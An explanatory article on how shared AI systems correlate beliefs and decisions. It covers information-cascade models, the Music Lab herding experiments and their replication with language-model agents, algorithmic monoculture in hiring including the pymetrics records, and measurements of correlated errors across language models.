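# How Shared AI Systems Correlate Beliefs and Decisions

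## Information cascades and the song-chart experiments

Groups often judge better than their members do, because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If 101 people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in ten thousand questions. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, as often as any one member.

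Shared AI systems can reduce that independence. Many listeners find music through the same recommender system (software that chooses or ranks what each user sees, usually from records of past behaviour). Many employers screen applicants with the same algorithm, and many people ask questions of the same language model (an AI system that writes and answers questions after training on large amounts of text). Each user may be better informed than before, but the group may hold fewer separate pieces of evidence. If so, errors that would have cancelled out add up instead.

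Economists studied a version of this problem long before shared AI systems were common. They asked how sensible people who watch each other can all end up wrong. They started from the *private signal*, evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly, such as a friend's tip about a restaurant. Others see only what that person then does. *Herding* means moving one's choice toward what others have chosen. An *information cascade* is the extreme case, a run of choices in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their private signals.

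### How a cascade starts

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) explained the idea with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. Common knowledge favours A very slightly, by 51 to 49, and each person also has a private signal, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first one's signal favoured A. It cancels out her own signal for B, so she relies on the 51 to 49 and goes to A too. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up at A, although the pooled evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

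Everyone in this example acts reasonably. The second person loses nothing by following the first, but her choice hides her evidence from everyone who chooses after her. Banerjee called this harm the "herd externality". To avoid it, a population might agree in advance to stop its first few members from seeing each other's choices.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), published the same year, named the phenomenon and modeled it with a queue of people choosing between two actions. Suppose that in such a queue, A and B are equally likely to be the better option, each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and each person sees the choices of everyone ahead but not their signals. Suppose also, as Banerjee did, that a person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows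 her own signal.

The first person has only her own signal, so her choice reveals it. The second person knows her signal and his own. If the two match, he makes the same choice she did. If they differ, they cancel out and he follows his own, so his choice reveals his signal in either case.

If the first two people both chose A, the third knows of two signals for A. Even if her own signal is for B, the count is two to one and the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of A, so she chooses A. The fourth person knows she would have chosen A whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her choice. He chooses A for the same reason, and so does everyone after him. If the first two people chose differently, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

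The queue can therefore be analyzed in pairs. A pair agrees on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, agrees on the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and splits with probability 0.42, in which case the outcome depends on the next pair. Everyone after the first pair to agree gives the same answer as that pair. The chance that this answer is wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. For signals of accuracy *p*, it is (1 − *p*)²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

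That is about half the error rate of a person deciding alone, so watching others helps. But the error rate would be far lower if people pooled their signals. On average, people's choices reveal only about three and a half people's signals, however long the queue grows. If people could see signals instead of choices, later signals would eventually outweigh misleading early ones.

The chance of a wrong cascade depends on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues had people toss a coin when their evidence was evenly balanced, which makes the second person's agreement weaker evidence. Their formula puts that chance at about 24.7% for the same 70% signals. They also stressed that cascades are fragile. A thousand people may agree because of only two signals, so a modest piece of public news can make them all switch. They offered this as an explanation of fads.

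### When everyone asks the same adviser

In a constructed variation, each person in the queue replaces their private signal with the answer of an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If everyone has a different adviser and the advisers' mistakes are independent, the arithmetic is unchanged, and the crowd settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.04/0.68, or about 5.9%. If everyone has the same adviser, the first two people always agree, and the crowd is wrong whenever the adviser is, which is 20% of the time.

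| What each person relies on | Accuracy of that evidence | Chance the crowd settles on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own private signal | 70% | 15.5% |
| A separate, independent adviser | 80% | 5.9% |
| One adviser shared by all | 80% | 20% |

The crowd does worse with the shared adviser than in the original queue, even though every individual has better evidence. At these settings, a shared adviser beats the original cascade only if it is right more than 84.5% of the time.

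The example assumes that people do not discount for the shared source. The second person in the queue hears from the adviser what the first person evidently heard, counts this as two independent opinions, and feels about 94% sure. The third feels more than 98% sure. The correct figure is 80% for everyone in the queue. Someone who realised this would see that the people ahead of her add no information, and would have a reason to use her own private signal again.

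Discounting for the shared source would not necessarily make the crowd more accurate. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models users of a social platform who judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression, sees earlier users' judgments, and sees the same AI credibility label as everyone else. The users are fully rational and count the label only once. If the AI is at least as accurate as a private impression, the first user follows it regardless of her own impression. Her judgment therefore reveals nothing about that impression, and the same is true of every later user. A label that is 80% accurate weighs as much as about 1.6 private signals of 70% accuracy, so it outweighs any one user's impression, and this crowd too is wrong 20% of the time. Discounting corrects users' confidence but doesn't change their choices.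 Private impressions can correct the AI only when it is less accurate than a person, and then they can also overturn it when it is right.

Real users seem more stubborn than that. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average user gave the AI less weight than her own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. Only a minority gave it enough weight to follow it immediately. In simulations, the crowd stayed better informed when different users saw different AI signals.

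Copying visible choices and consulting a common source are separate routes to correlated decisions, and they need different remedies. Copying requires that people can see what others did, so hiding earlier choices stops it. People who copy also still have their unused private signals, which is part of why a cascade can break. A common source can correlate decisions even when people decide simultaneously and can't see each other's choices, so the remedy is to give them other sources or evidence of their own. Many real systems combine the two routes. A chart sorted by popularity both records earlier choices and serves as a single list that everyone consults, and a recommender that learns from clicks it has influenced adds a further feedback loop.

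### Music Lab

A hit chart records only one history, so nobody can tell from the chart alone whether the top song would have won a second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running several histories side by side. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants entered an "independent world", where they couldn't see other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight "influence worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and kept its own counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in a randomly ordered grid and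 once with the songs in a single column, sorted by download count in the influence worlds.

A song's popularity in the independent world was the measure of its quality. In both experiments, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one. The hits also differed from one influence world to another. Both effects were larger when the list was sorted by popularity. Songs at the very top and bottom of the independent ranking mostly stayed near the top and bottom in the influence worlds, but those in between could finish almost anywhere.

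Salganik and colleagues cautioned that their result resembles an information cascade but is not one. Participants could hear the music for themselves, they chose among 48 songs instead of two options, and there was no correct answer, so "herding" is a safer term than "cascade".

The herding might not have lasted. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzed the data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds, the later downloads tracked quality more closely. In the first experiment, the rank correlations rose from 0.57–0.69 in the earlier half to 0.73–0.81 in the later half, nearly as high as random samples from the independent world would show.

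Van de Rijt's explanation depends on how strongly people respond to popularity. For an inferior option to stay on top, each new group of choosers must pick it at least as often as earlier groups did. Suppose 15% of people would prefer song A to song B if left alone, but by chance 95% of the early choosers took A. If later choosers weigh the chart and their own taste equally, about 55% of them take A. The running share falls to 75%, the next group sees a weaker signal, and A's lead keeps shrinking. Lock-in requires a much stronger response to popularity. Van de Rijt found the response too weak even in laboratory games designed to produce cascades, where subjects earn money for correctly guessing which of two urns a coloured ball came from. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next subjects guessed wrong, so they copied a lot, but not enough to sustain the error.

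Music Lab ended before its worlds had converged, so the reanalysis shows which way they were moving but not where they would have ended up. Van de Rijt's own longer experiment, which tested seven choices between two options, did run to convergence, and the better-liked option won every time. These results apply only where unpopular options remain easy to find, which is not the case in a shop with limited shelf space or a feed that stops showing them.

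### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Music Lab in October 2026 with 168,480 agents from 13 language models. Each agent was a fresh call to a model with an invented persona consisting of an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres of music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent took its turn.

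Each model filled 17 worlds of its own. In the one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each and showed the counts beside the titles. Eight of them listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and eight sorted them by count (strong influence).

Seeing the counts shifted every model's choices away from those it made independently. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of market shares match and grows as they move apart. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence, but the models varied widely. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far.

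Outcomes also became unpredictable. Unpredictability is measured as in Music Lab, by the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds that started out identical. It was near zero when agents chose independently. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence. Under strong influence, only GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people. Outcomes were unpredictable because they depended on what the first 30 agents chose. The table gives correlations under strong influence for people and four of the models.

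| Population | Final popularity with independent popularity | First 30 choosers with all later ones |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With the two weakest models in the table, later agents repeated whatever ranking the first 30 had happened to produce, almost regardless of what the model would have recommended without counts.

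In van de Rijt's split-half test, human choices had moved back toward quality in 15 of 16 worlds. When Hashemi and colleagues applied the same test to the models, the models' choices moved both toward and away from quality, with an average change near zero under strong influence. The models might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a composite ability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of statistical significance. For unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent baseline, the correlations were −0.73 and −0.72. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, herded less than the others. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of ability from those of size, training method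 or reasoning. The more capable models strayed less to begin with, but they did not reliably correct themselves.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on groups of AI agents that decide cases in turn, describes a contrary result. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The tasks differ because these agents saw earlier agents' positions and rationales rather than bare counts, and the paper suggests that capable models write rationales that are hard to disagree with. Size is also a rough measure of capability, and copies of one model may agree because each would have given the same answer alone.

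That last possibility may also apply to the song experiment, because each population consisted of a single model. Even when no counts were shown, the models' recommendations were more concentrated than people's downloads. The average Gini coefficient, which is zero when all songs have equal shares and approaches one when a single song gets everything, was 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people. Differences in songs and tasks could account for some of that gap, but one would also expect a gap when the same model produces the choices of 1,440 personas. Mixing several models might help, to the extent that they do not share the same errors.

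The comparison with people can only be qualitative. Music Lab's participants listened to songs, whereas the models read between 131 and 172 words of lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues chose text because few models accept audio and running so many agents on it would have cost too much. People also downloaded songs, whereas agents recommended them, and people decided how many to sample. Lyrics may give an agent less to weigh against the counts than a recording gives a listener, which could exaggerate the models' herding. The sorted list may exaggerate human herding, because people strongly prefer songs near the top of a list and most of the models do not. Some of the apparent human herding may therefore be a reluctance to scroll. A quantitative comparison would require a human experiment with the same lyrics and rules.

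The way a model receives social information also affects herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier herding experiment that told models how many peers had chosen each answer. The models recognised what the experiment was testing. When they instead had to infer their peers' views from a conversation, the herding shrank and in some set-ups vanished. Hashemi's agents also saw explicit counts, although real charts display them too. *Steering the Herd* (2025) gave model agents private signals, as the 1992 theory does. The agents overreacted to signals that contradicted their prior beliefs, so they entered a cascade only after a stronger public consensus than the theory predicts. People in the urn games departed from the theory in the same direction.

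*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) showed that cascades among model agents can be predicted in a simple case. Here "cascade" means the spread of a post from contact to contact, a looser sense than the one above. Baumann and Starnini repeatedly asked a small model whether it would share a political post that some number of its contacts had shared, and used the answers to predict how far the post would travel through networks of 1,000 such agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations, including the point at which a post takes off, but only when the measurements recorded how many contacts an agent had. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The test covered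 one model, one prompt and four posts. Its agents had no memory and saw only the count, so a close match is unsurprising. Predicting the behavior of agents that remember earlier exchanges or read each other's arguments would require much fuller measurement.

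## Employers that screen applicants with the same algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms sharing a ranking of applicants can end up with worse hires than if each used its own, even when the shared ranking is more accurate than any of theirs. This can happen because two firms cannot hire the same person, so a firm that loses its favourite candidate to a rival has to take someone further down its list. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. The name comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop. In a *polyculture*, decision-makers rely on different, independently made algorithms or judgments.

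### Two firms and a better ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms see only noisy rankings. A firm can make its own ranking or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than a firm's own ranking, but if both firms use it, they get identical rankings. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

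A firm that hires second and shares its rival's ranking always gets the candidate in second place. With its own ranking, it gets its first choice unless the rival has already hired that candidate, in which case it gets its second. A separate ranking of equal accuracy therefore helps if, when the two rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. This is one of the theorem's two conditions, and it is not guaranteed, because disagreement is a sign that the ranking may be wrong about the top candidate. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, since such a rival more often leaves a good candidate available.

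If both conditions hold, then for any accuracy of the private rankings there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people if both kept their own rankings. When the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the private rankings, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own ranking, because that ranking is independent of the rival's. If the algorithm improves enough, the firm does equally well with either. But its rival is still using the algorithm, and the firm would do better if the rival didn't. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used it. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm does better by adopting it, but both still end up worse off than if they had kept their own rankings.

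Suppose three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order. A smaller φ means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 0.5 for private rankings, the correct order has weight 1, the two orders with one inverted pair have weight 0.5 each, the two with two inverted pairs have 0.25 each, and the reverse order has 0.125. The weights add up to 2.625, so a private ranking is entirely correct 38% of the time and puts Ana first 57% of the time. If φ is 0.46 for the algorithm, these figures rise to 41% and 60%.

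| Rankings in use | Expected value for each firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 1.241 | 2.483 |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its own | 1.277 with the algorithm, 1.229 without | 2.505 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 | 2.472 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whether or not its rival has switched. Its average result rises from 1.229 to 1.236 if the rival has switched, and from 1.241 to 1.277 if it hasn't. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up about half a percent worse off than when both used their own rankings. The firm that hires first benefits from the algorithm's better ranking, averaging 1.472 instead of 1.429, but the firm that hires second loses more, averaging 1.000 instead of 1.054.

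With these candidates and private rankings, the trap exists only if the algorithm's φ is between about 0.45 and 0.47. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, the two firms won't both adopt it, and if it is more accurate, its accuracy makes up for the lost independence. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. The firms lose about 4% in an example with normally distributed errors, and each firm's expected value falls from 0.552 to 0.551 in one with three firms and four candidates.

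The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Mallows rankings always satisfy both conditions. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, the firm that hires second gains nothing from an independent ranking of equal accuracy, so monoculture does no harm. With some other kinds of error and a larger pool of candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

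### A limit on the firms' loss

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses its source of rankings in its own interest, the candidates the firms hire are together worth, in expectation, at least half as much as under the best possible assignment of sources. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources.

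The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are "stochastically consistent". This means that, for any two candidates, if everyone else's place is fixed, the better of the two is at least as likely as the worse one to get the higher remaining place. Mallows rankings meet this condition, as do rankings based on scores with independent, normally distributed errors.

The argument compares the firms' selfish choices with the best assignment of sources to firms. Under the selfish choices, firms earlier in the queue may already have hired some of the candidates that later firms would hire under the best assignment. If the candidates already taken account for at least half of the best total, the selfish total includes them and so is at least half of the best total. Otherwise, the candidates still available when the firms that would hire them take their turns account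 for more than half of the best total. Each of those firms could switch to the source it uses in the best assignment and, by consistency, hire someone at least as good on average as the candidate it would have hired there. Since no firm gains by switching, these firms must already be getting at least that much.

With many firms, the loss can come close to half the value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' worst case, one candidate is worth 1, another slightly less, and a vast number of others nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and shuffles the rest. A second puts both good candidates somewhere near the top. Every firm prefers the first ranking because it gives the firm a chance at the very best candidate, so the other good candidate almost always goes unhired. The total value would be highest if every firm used the second ranking, which would also be a monoculture.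 The factor of two therefore measures the loss from selfish choice, which sharing may or may not cause. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own ranking, but it is only 1.4% higher than when both use the algorithm.

Bias weakens the guarantee. If a source can favour the worse of two candidates, but only to a limited degree, the bound rises gradually above two. If there is no limit on how wrong the rankings can be, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

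### Rejection by every employer

These results measure the quality of the people hired. A rejected applicant is concerned with whether the next employer will give her a fresh chance. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this with *outcome homogenization*, the share of people whom every decision-maker fails divided by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In hiring, being failed by every decision-maker means being rejected by every employer one applies to, which is called *systemic rejection*.

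Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the decisions were independent, 64 people (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%) would get three rejections. If 160 people do, the measure is 160/64 = 2.5. If all three employers use one algorithm with the same cutoff, they reject the same 400 people, and the measure is 400/64 = 6.25. Each employer rejects 40% of applicants in every case, so an audit of one employer at a time would miss the difference.

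Bommasani, Creel and colleagues then tested whether models built from shared parts fail the same people, counting a wrong prediction as a failure. Using German credit records, US census records and a third dataset, they trained a separate model for each of several predictions about the same people, such as whether someone has a job or has health insurance. The models either all learned from the same individuals' records or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing records generally raised homogenization while leaving error rates almost unchanged, although in some settings homogenization stayed the same or fell. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where homogenization stayed close to 1. Checking only for group disparities could therefore miss people whom every model gets wrong.

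The results were less clear for foundation models, general models on which developers build many products. Image classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers built on one foundation model, CLIP, the opposite of what Bommasani, Creel and colleagues had predicted. The researchers conjecture that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up quirks of the small set of celebrity photographs they all learned from, while CLIP's much broader training made the others less prone to this. With both images and text, fitting a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model led to more homogeneous failures than retraining the whole model.

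### The pymetrics records

Four years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provided evidence from real hiring, using records from pymetrics. The company screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

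For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers rarely considered applicants marked "do not recommend", so the study counts that mark as a rejection. Most classifiers served a single employer, and only 42 served more than one. But the classifiers had a common design, and twelve of the games were the same for everyone. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application made in that time.

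Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every application had an independent 50% chance of a recommendation, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. The study's baseline, which uses the actual rejection rate of each position, was also well below the observed figures for every number of applications.

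Systemic rejection would be somewhat more common than independence predicts even without a common vendor. If some applicants are stronger than others and employers can tell, employers that screen separately and carefully will often reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate this effect from shared mistakes. They compared their results with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection there was no more common than independence predicts, but the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The contrast is suggestive, but it does not show that the common vendor caused all of the excess.

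The researchers also asked whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. They had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people, each of whom received at least 52 recommendations. But people do not apply for hundreds of jobs in every industry, so the researchers ran a more realistic version in which people applied only to positions that other applicants had tried alongside the ones they had really chosen. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

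The pymetrics systems classified game results and did not use language models to read résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) reports that many organisations now screen résumés with general-purpose language models that they have not adapted to the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models tend to make the same mistakes, so an applicant may not get a fresh chance from an employer that uses a different vendor. But the pymetrics figures cannot show how often language models reject the same person everywhere.

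### A fixed number of jobs

If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and every job is filled, ten people end up without one, however the employers choose. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) builds this constraint into a model of a large labour market. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff, applicants take the offer they like best, and the cutoff adjusts until all jobs are filled. Under polyculture, an applicant gets a separate estimate from each firm and needs only one to be high enough. That gives everyone more chances, so the cutoff has to be higher, and the same number of people are hired as under monoculture.

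Sharing an algorithm changes who gets hired. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob. Under monoculture, where every firm uses the same estimate, one unlucky estimate can keep her from getting any job. Under polyculture, where each firm makes its own estimate, each candidate's highest estimate counts. If there are many firms and extreme errors are rare enough, as with normally distributed errors, luck raises everyone's highest estimate by about the same amount, so Alice's is higher than Bob's. As the number of firms grows, the market comes closer to hiring only the best candidates, even though the firms don't share information. But if huge errors are common, luck almost entirely determines who gets hired under polyculture.

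Peng and Garg tested this in simulated markets of five firms, using models trained on census records and treating people with high incomes as the good candidates. In Texas, firms using five different models selected more good candidates than firms all sharing any one of those models in 47 of 50 trials. In California, they did so in only 19 of 50. Applicants may still benefit from monoculture. Anyone above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them, so in the model everyone who gets hired gets their first choice of employer. Polyculture also favors people who can send more applications.

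*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual complaint about exclusion fails. If the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture, where employers all use the same algorithm, may change who is unemployed but does not leave more people unemployed. Without further assumptions, there is no reason to expect it to exclude a particular social group more often. If firms hired everyone above a fixed score, monoculture would lead to more applicants being rejected by every employer, but only because polyculture, where employers use different algorithms, would create more jobs, which is implausible. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that passing a screening algorithm without getting the job is worth little beyond encouragement or interview practice.

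The pymetrics study covers the screening stage, which this argument does not address. Its models recommended everyone above a fixed score, and each recommendation took up a recruiter's time but did not fill a job. Monoculture at this stage can therefore increase the number of people whose applications no human reads, even if the number of jobs stays the same. The study has no data on final hiring decisions, so it cannot show whether anyone stayed unemployed as a result or test the argument about the number of jobs.

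Hedden and Raghavan say that a monoculture in which rejected applicants cannot improve their chances is a caricature, because a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications. But pymetrics came close to this by reusing game results for 330 days. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect, and the study gives this some support. With one vendor's records, the researchers could check hundreds of positions, and they found that for about 11% of them, the vendor recommended Black applicants at a rate low enough to raise concern under US employment guidelines. The vendor's own researchers had pooled all positions, which hid the problem.

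Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent rankings contain more evidence than one ranking of the same quality, as with independent private signals. Separate decision-makers also explore more. If a good candidate starts poorly and everyone learns from the same records, everyone may stop considering her. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all give up on her. This problem is smaller in hiring, because firms that agree on the best candidate still have to hire other people and learn how they perform. Even so, polyculture did better than an ordinary monoculture in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated hiring.

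### Combining the rankings

Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the estimates the separate algorithms would have made. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they gave every firm the average of all the firms' independent estimates. This ensemble selected better candidates than polyculture, in which each firm uses only its own estimate, because every decision drew on all the evidence. Polyculture in turn did better than one ordinary shared algorithm.

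An ensemble may not be practical. Someone would have to collect the data and build the models that the separate firms would have built, or ask every hiring manager for an opinion, which defeats much of the purpose of using an algorithm. The gain also shrinks if the component models make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. An ensemble should make fewer mistakes, but it would not give applicants a separate chance at each firm, because an applicant it underrates is underrated at every firm.

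Another remedy is to use several models that make mistakes about different people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examine when this is possible with a single set of training data. Some mistakes result from random choices made during training. Retraining with different random choices can then produce a model that judges the person correctly, and under certain conditions the chance that every model misjudges her falls exponentially as the number of models grows. Other mistakes come from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, and the training sample contains 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes nobody like her, in which case every model trained on it may reject her, however many there are. With 5,000 people in the sample, that chance falls to 0.7%.

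## People who write and seek advice with the same language models

A language model mostly offers its users advice or wording, which they can ignore or check against another model, whereas a hiring algorithm makes decisions about people who did not choose it. Whether language models correlate people's beliefs therefore depends on whether different models make the same errors, how closely users follow the models, and whether many users' beliefs shift in the same direction.

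### How much a second model adds

Asking several models protects a user from errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For the 349 models, most questions had ten options, and the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

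*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made when estimating probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this result.

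A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent sources. If *n* sources have errors of the same typical size, and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging the sources reduces error variance as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For Spiro's three models, this is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.3 here.

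Some of that correlation reflects events nobody could have foreseen. For example, two forecasters who know a coin is fair will both say 50%, so their errors will be identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

The models Spiro used are now out of date. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models, which were right only 66% of the time, had a correlation of 0.20. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks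 and 0.38 on a harder one. The correlations for pairs from the same company were only slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 among 15 small models estimating quantities.

| Sources | Task | Error correlation | Value of three sources, in independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three older models (Spiro) | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
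| Three recent leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Fifteen models from nine companies (Chen) | General knowledge, mathematics and reasoning | 0.38–0.46 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Human forecasters (cited by Spiro) | Forecasting | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |

In every comparison of models in the table, three models were equivalent to fewer than two independent sources. The tasks and kinds of error differ between comparisons, so the table cannot show whether newer models are more independent than older ones.

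The formula also describes only the average error, not how often every model will be wrong at once. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies, all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have solved those problems. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models had predicted a little over 2%, though the true rate is uncertain with only 17 such problems.

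Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but can reduce accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the best combinations of forecasting models were those whose members were both accurate and different from each other. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other leading models.

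### Shared mistakes and hard questions

Models' errors would be somewhat correlated even if the models had nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Two models that err independently on each question will both be wrong 13% of the time. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall, so someone who didn't account for difficulty would expect both to be wrong only 9% of the time, and would measure an error correlation of 0.19.

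Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with a baseline that allows for how hard each question is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same gap in its knowledge, the questions affected simply look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed nearly independent, but the correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that there is some monoculture in the larger dataset, which includes many open models, but that the smaller one cannot settle the question.

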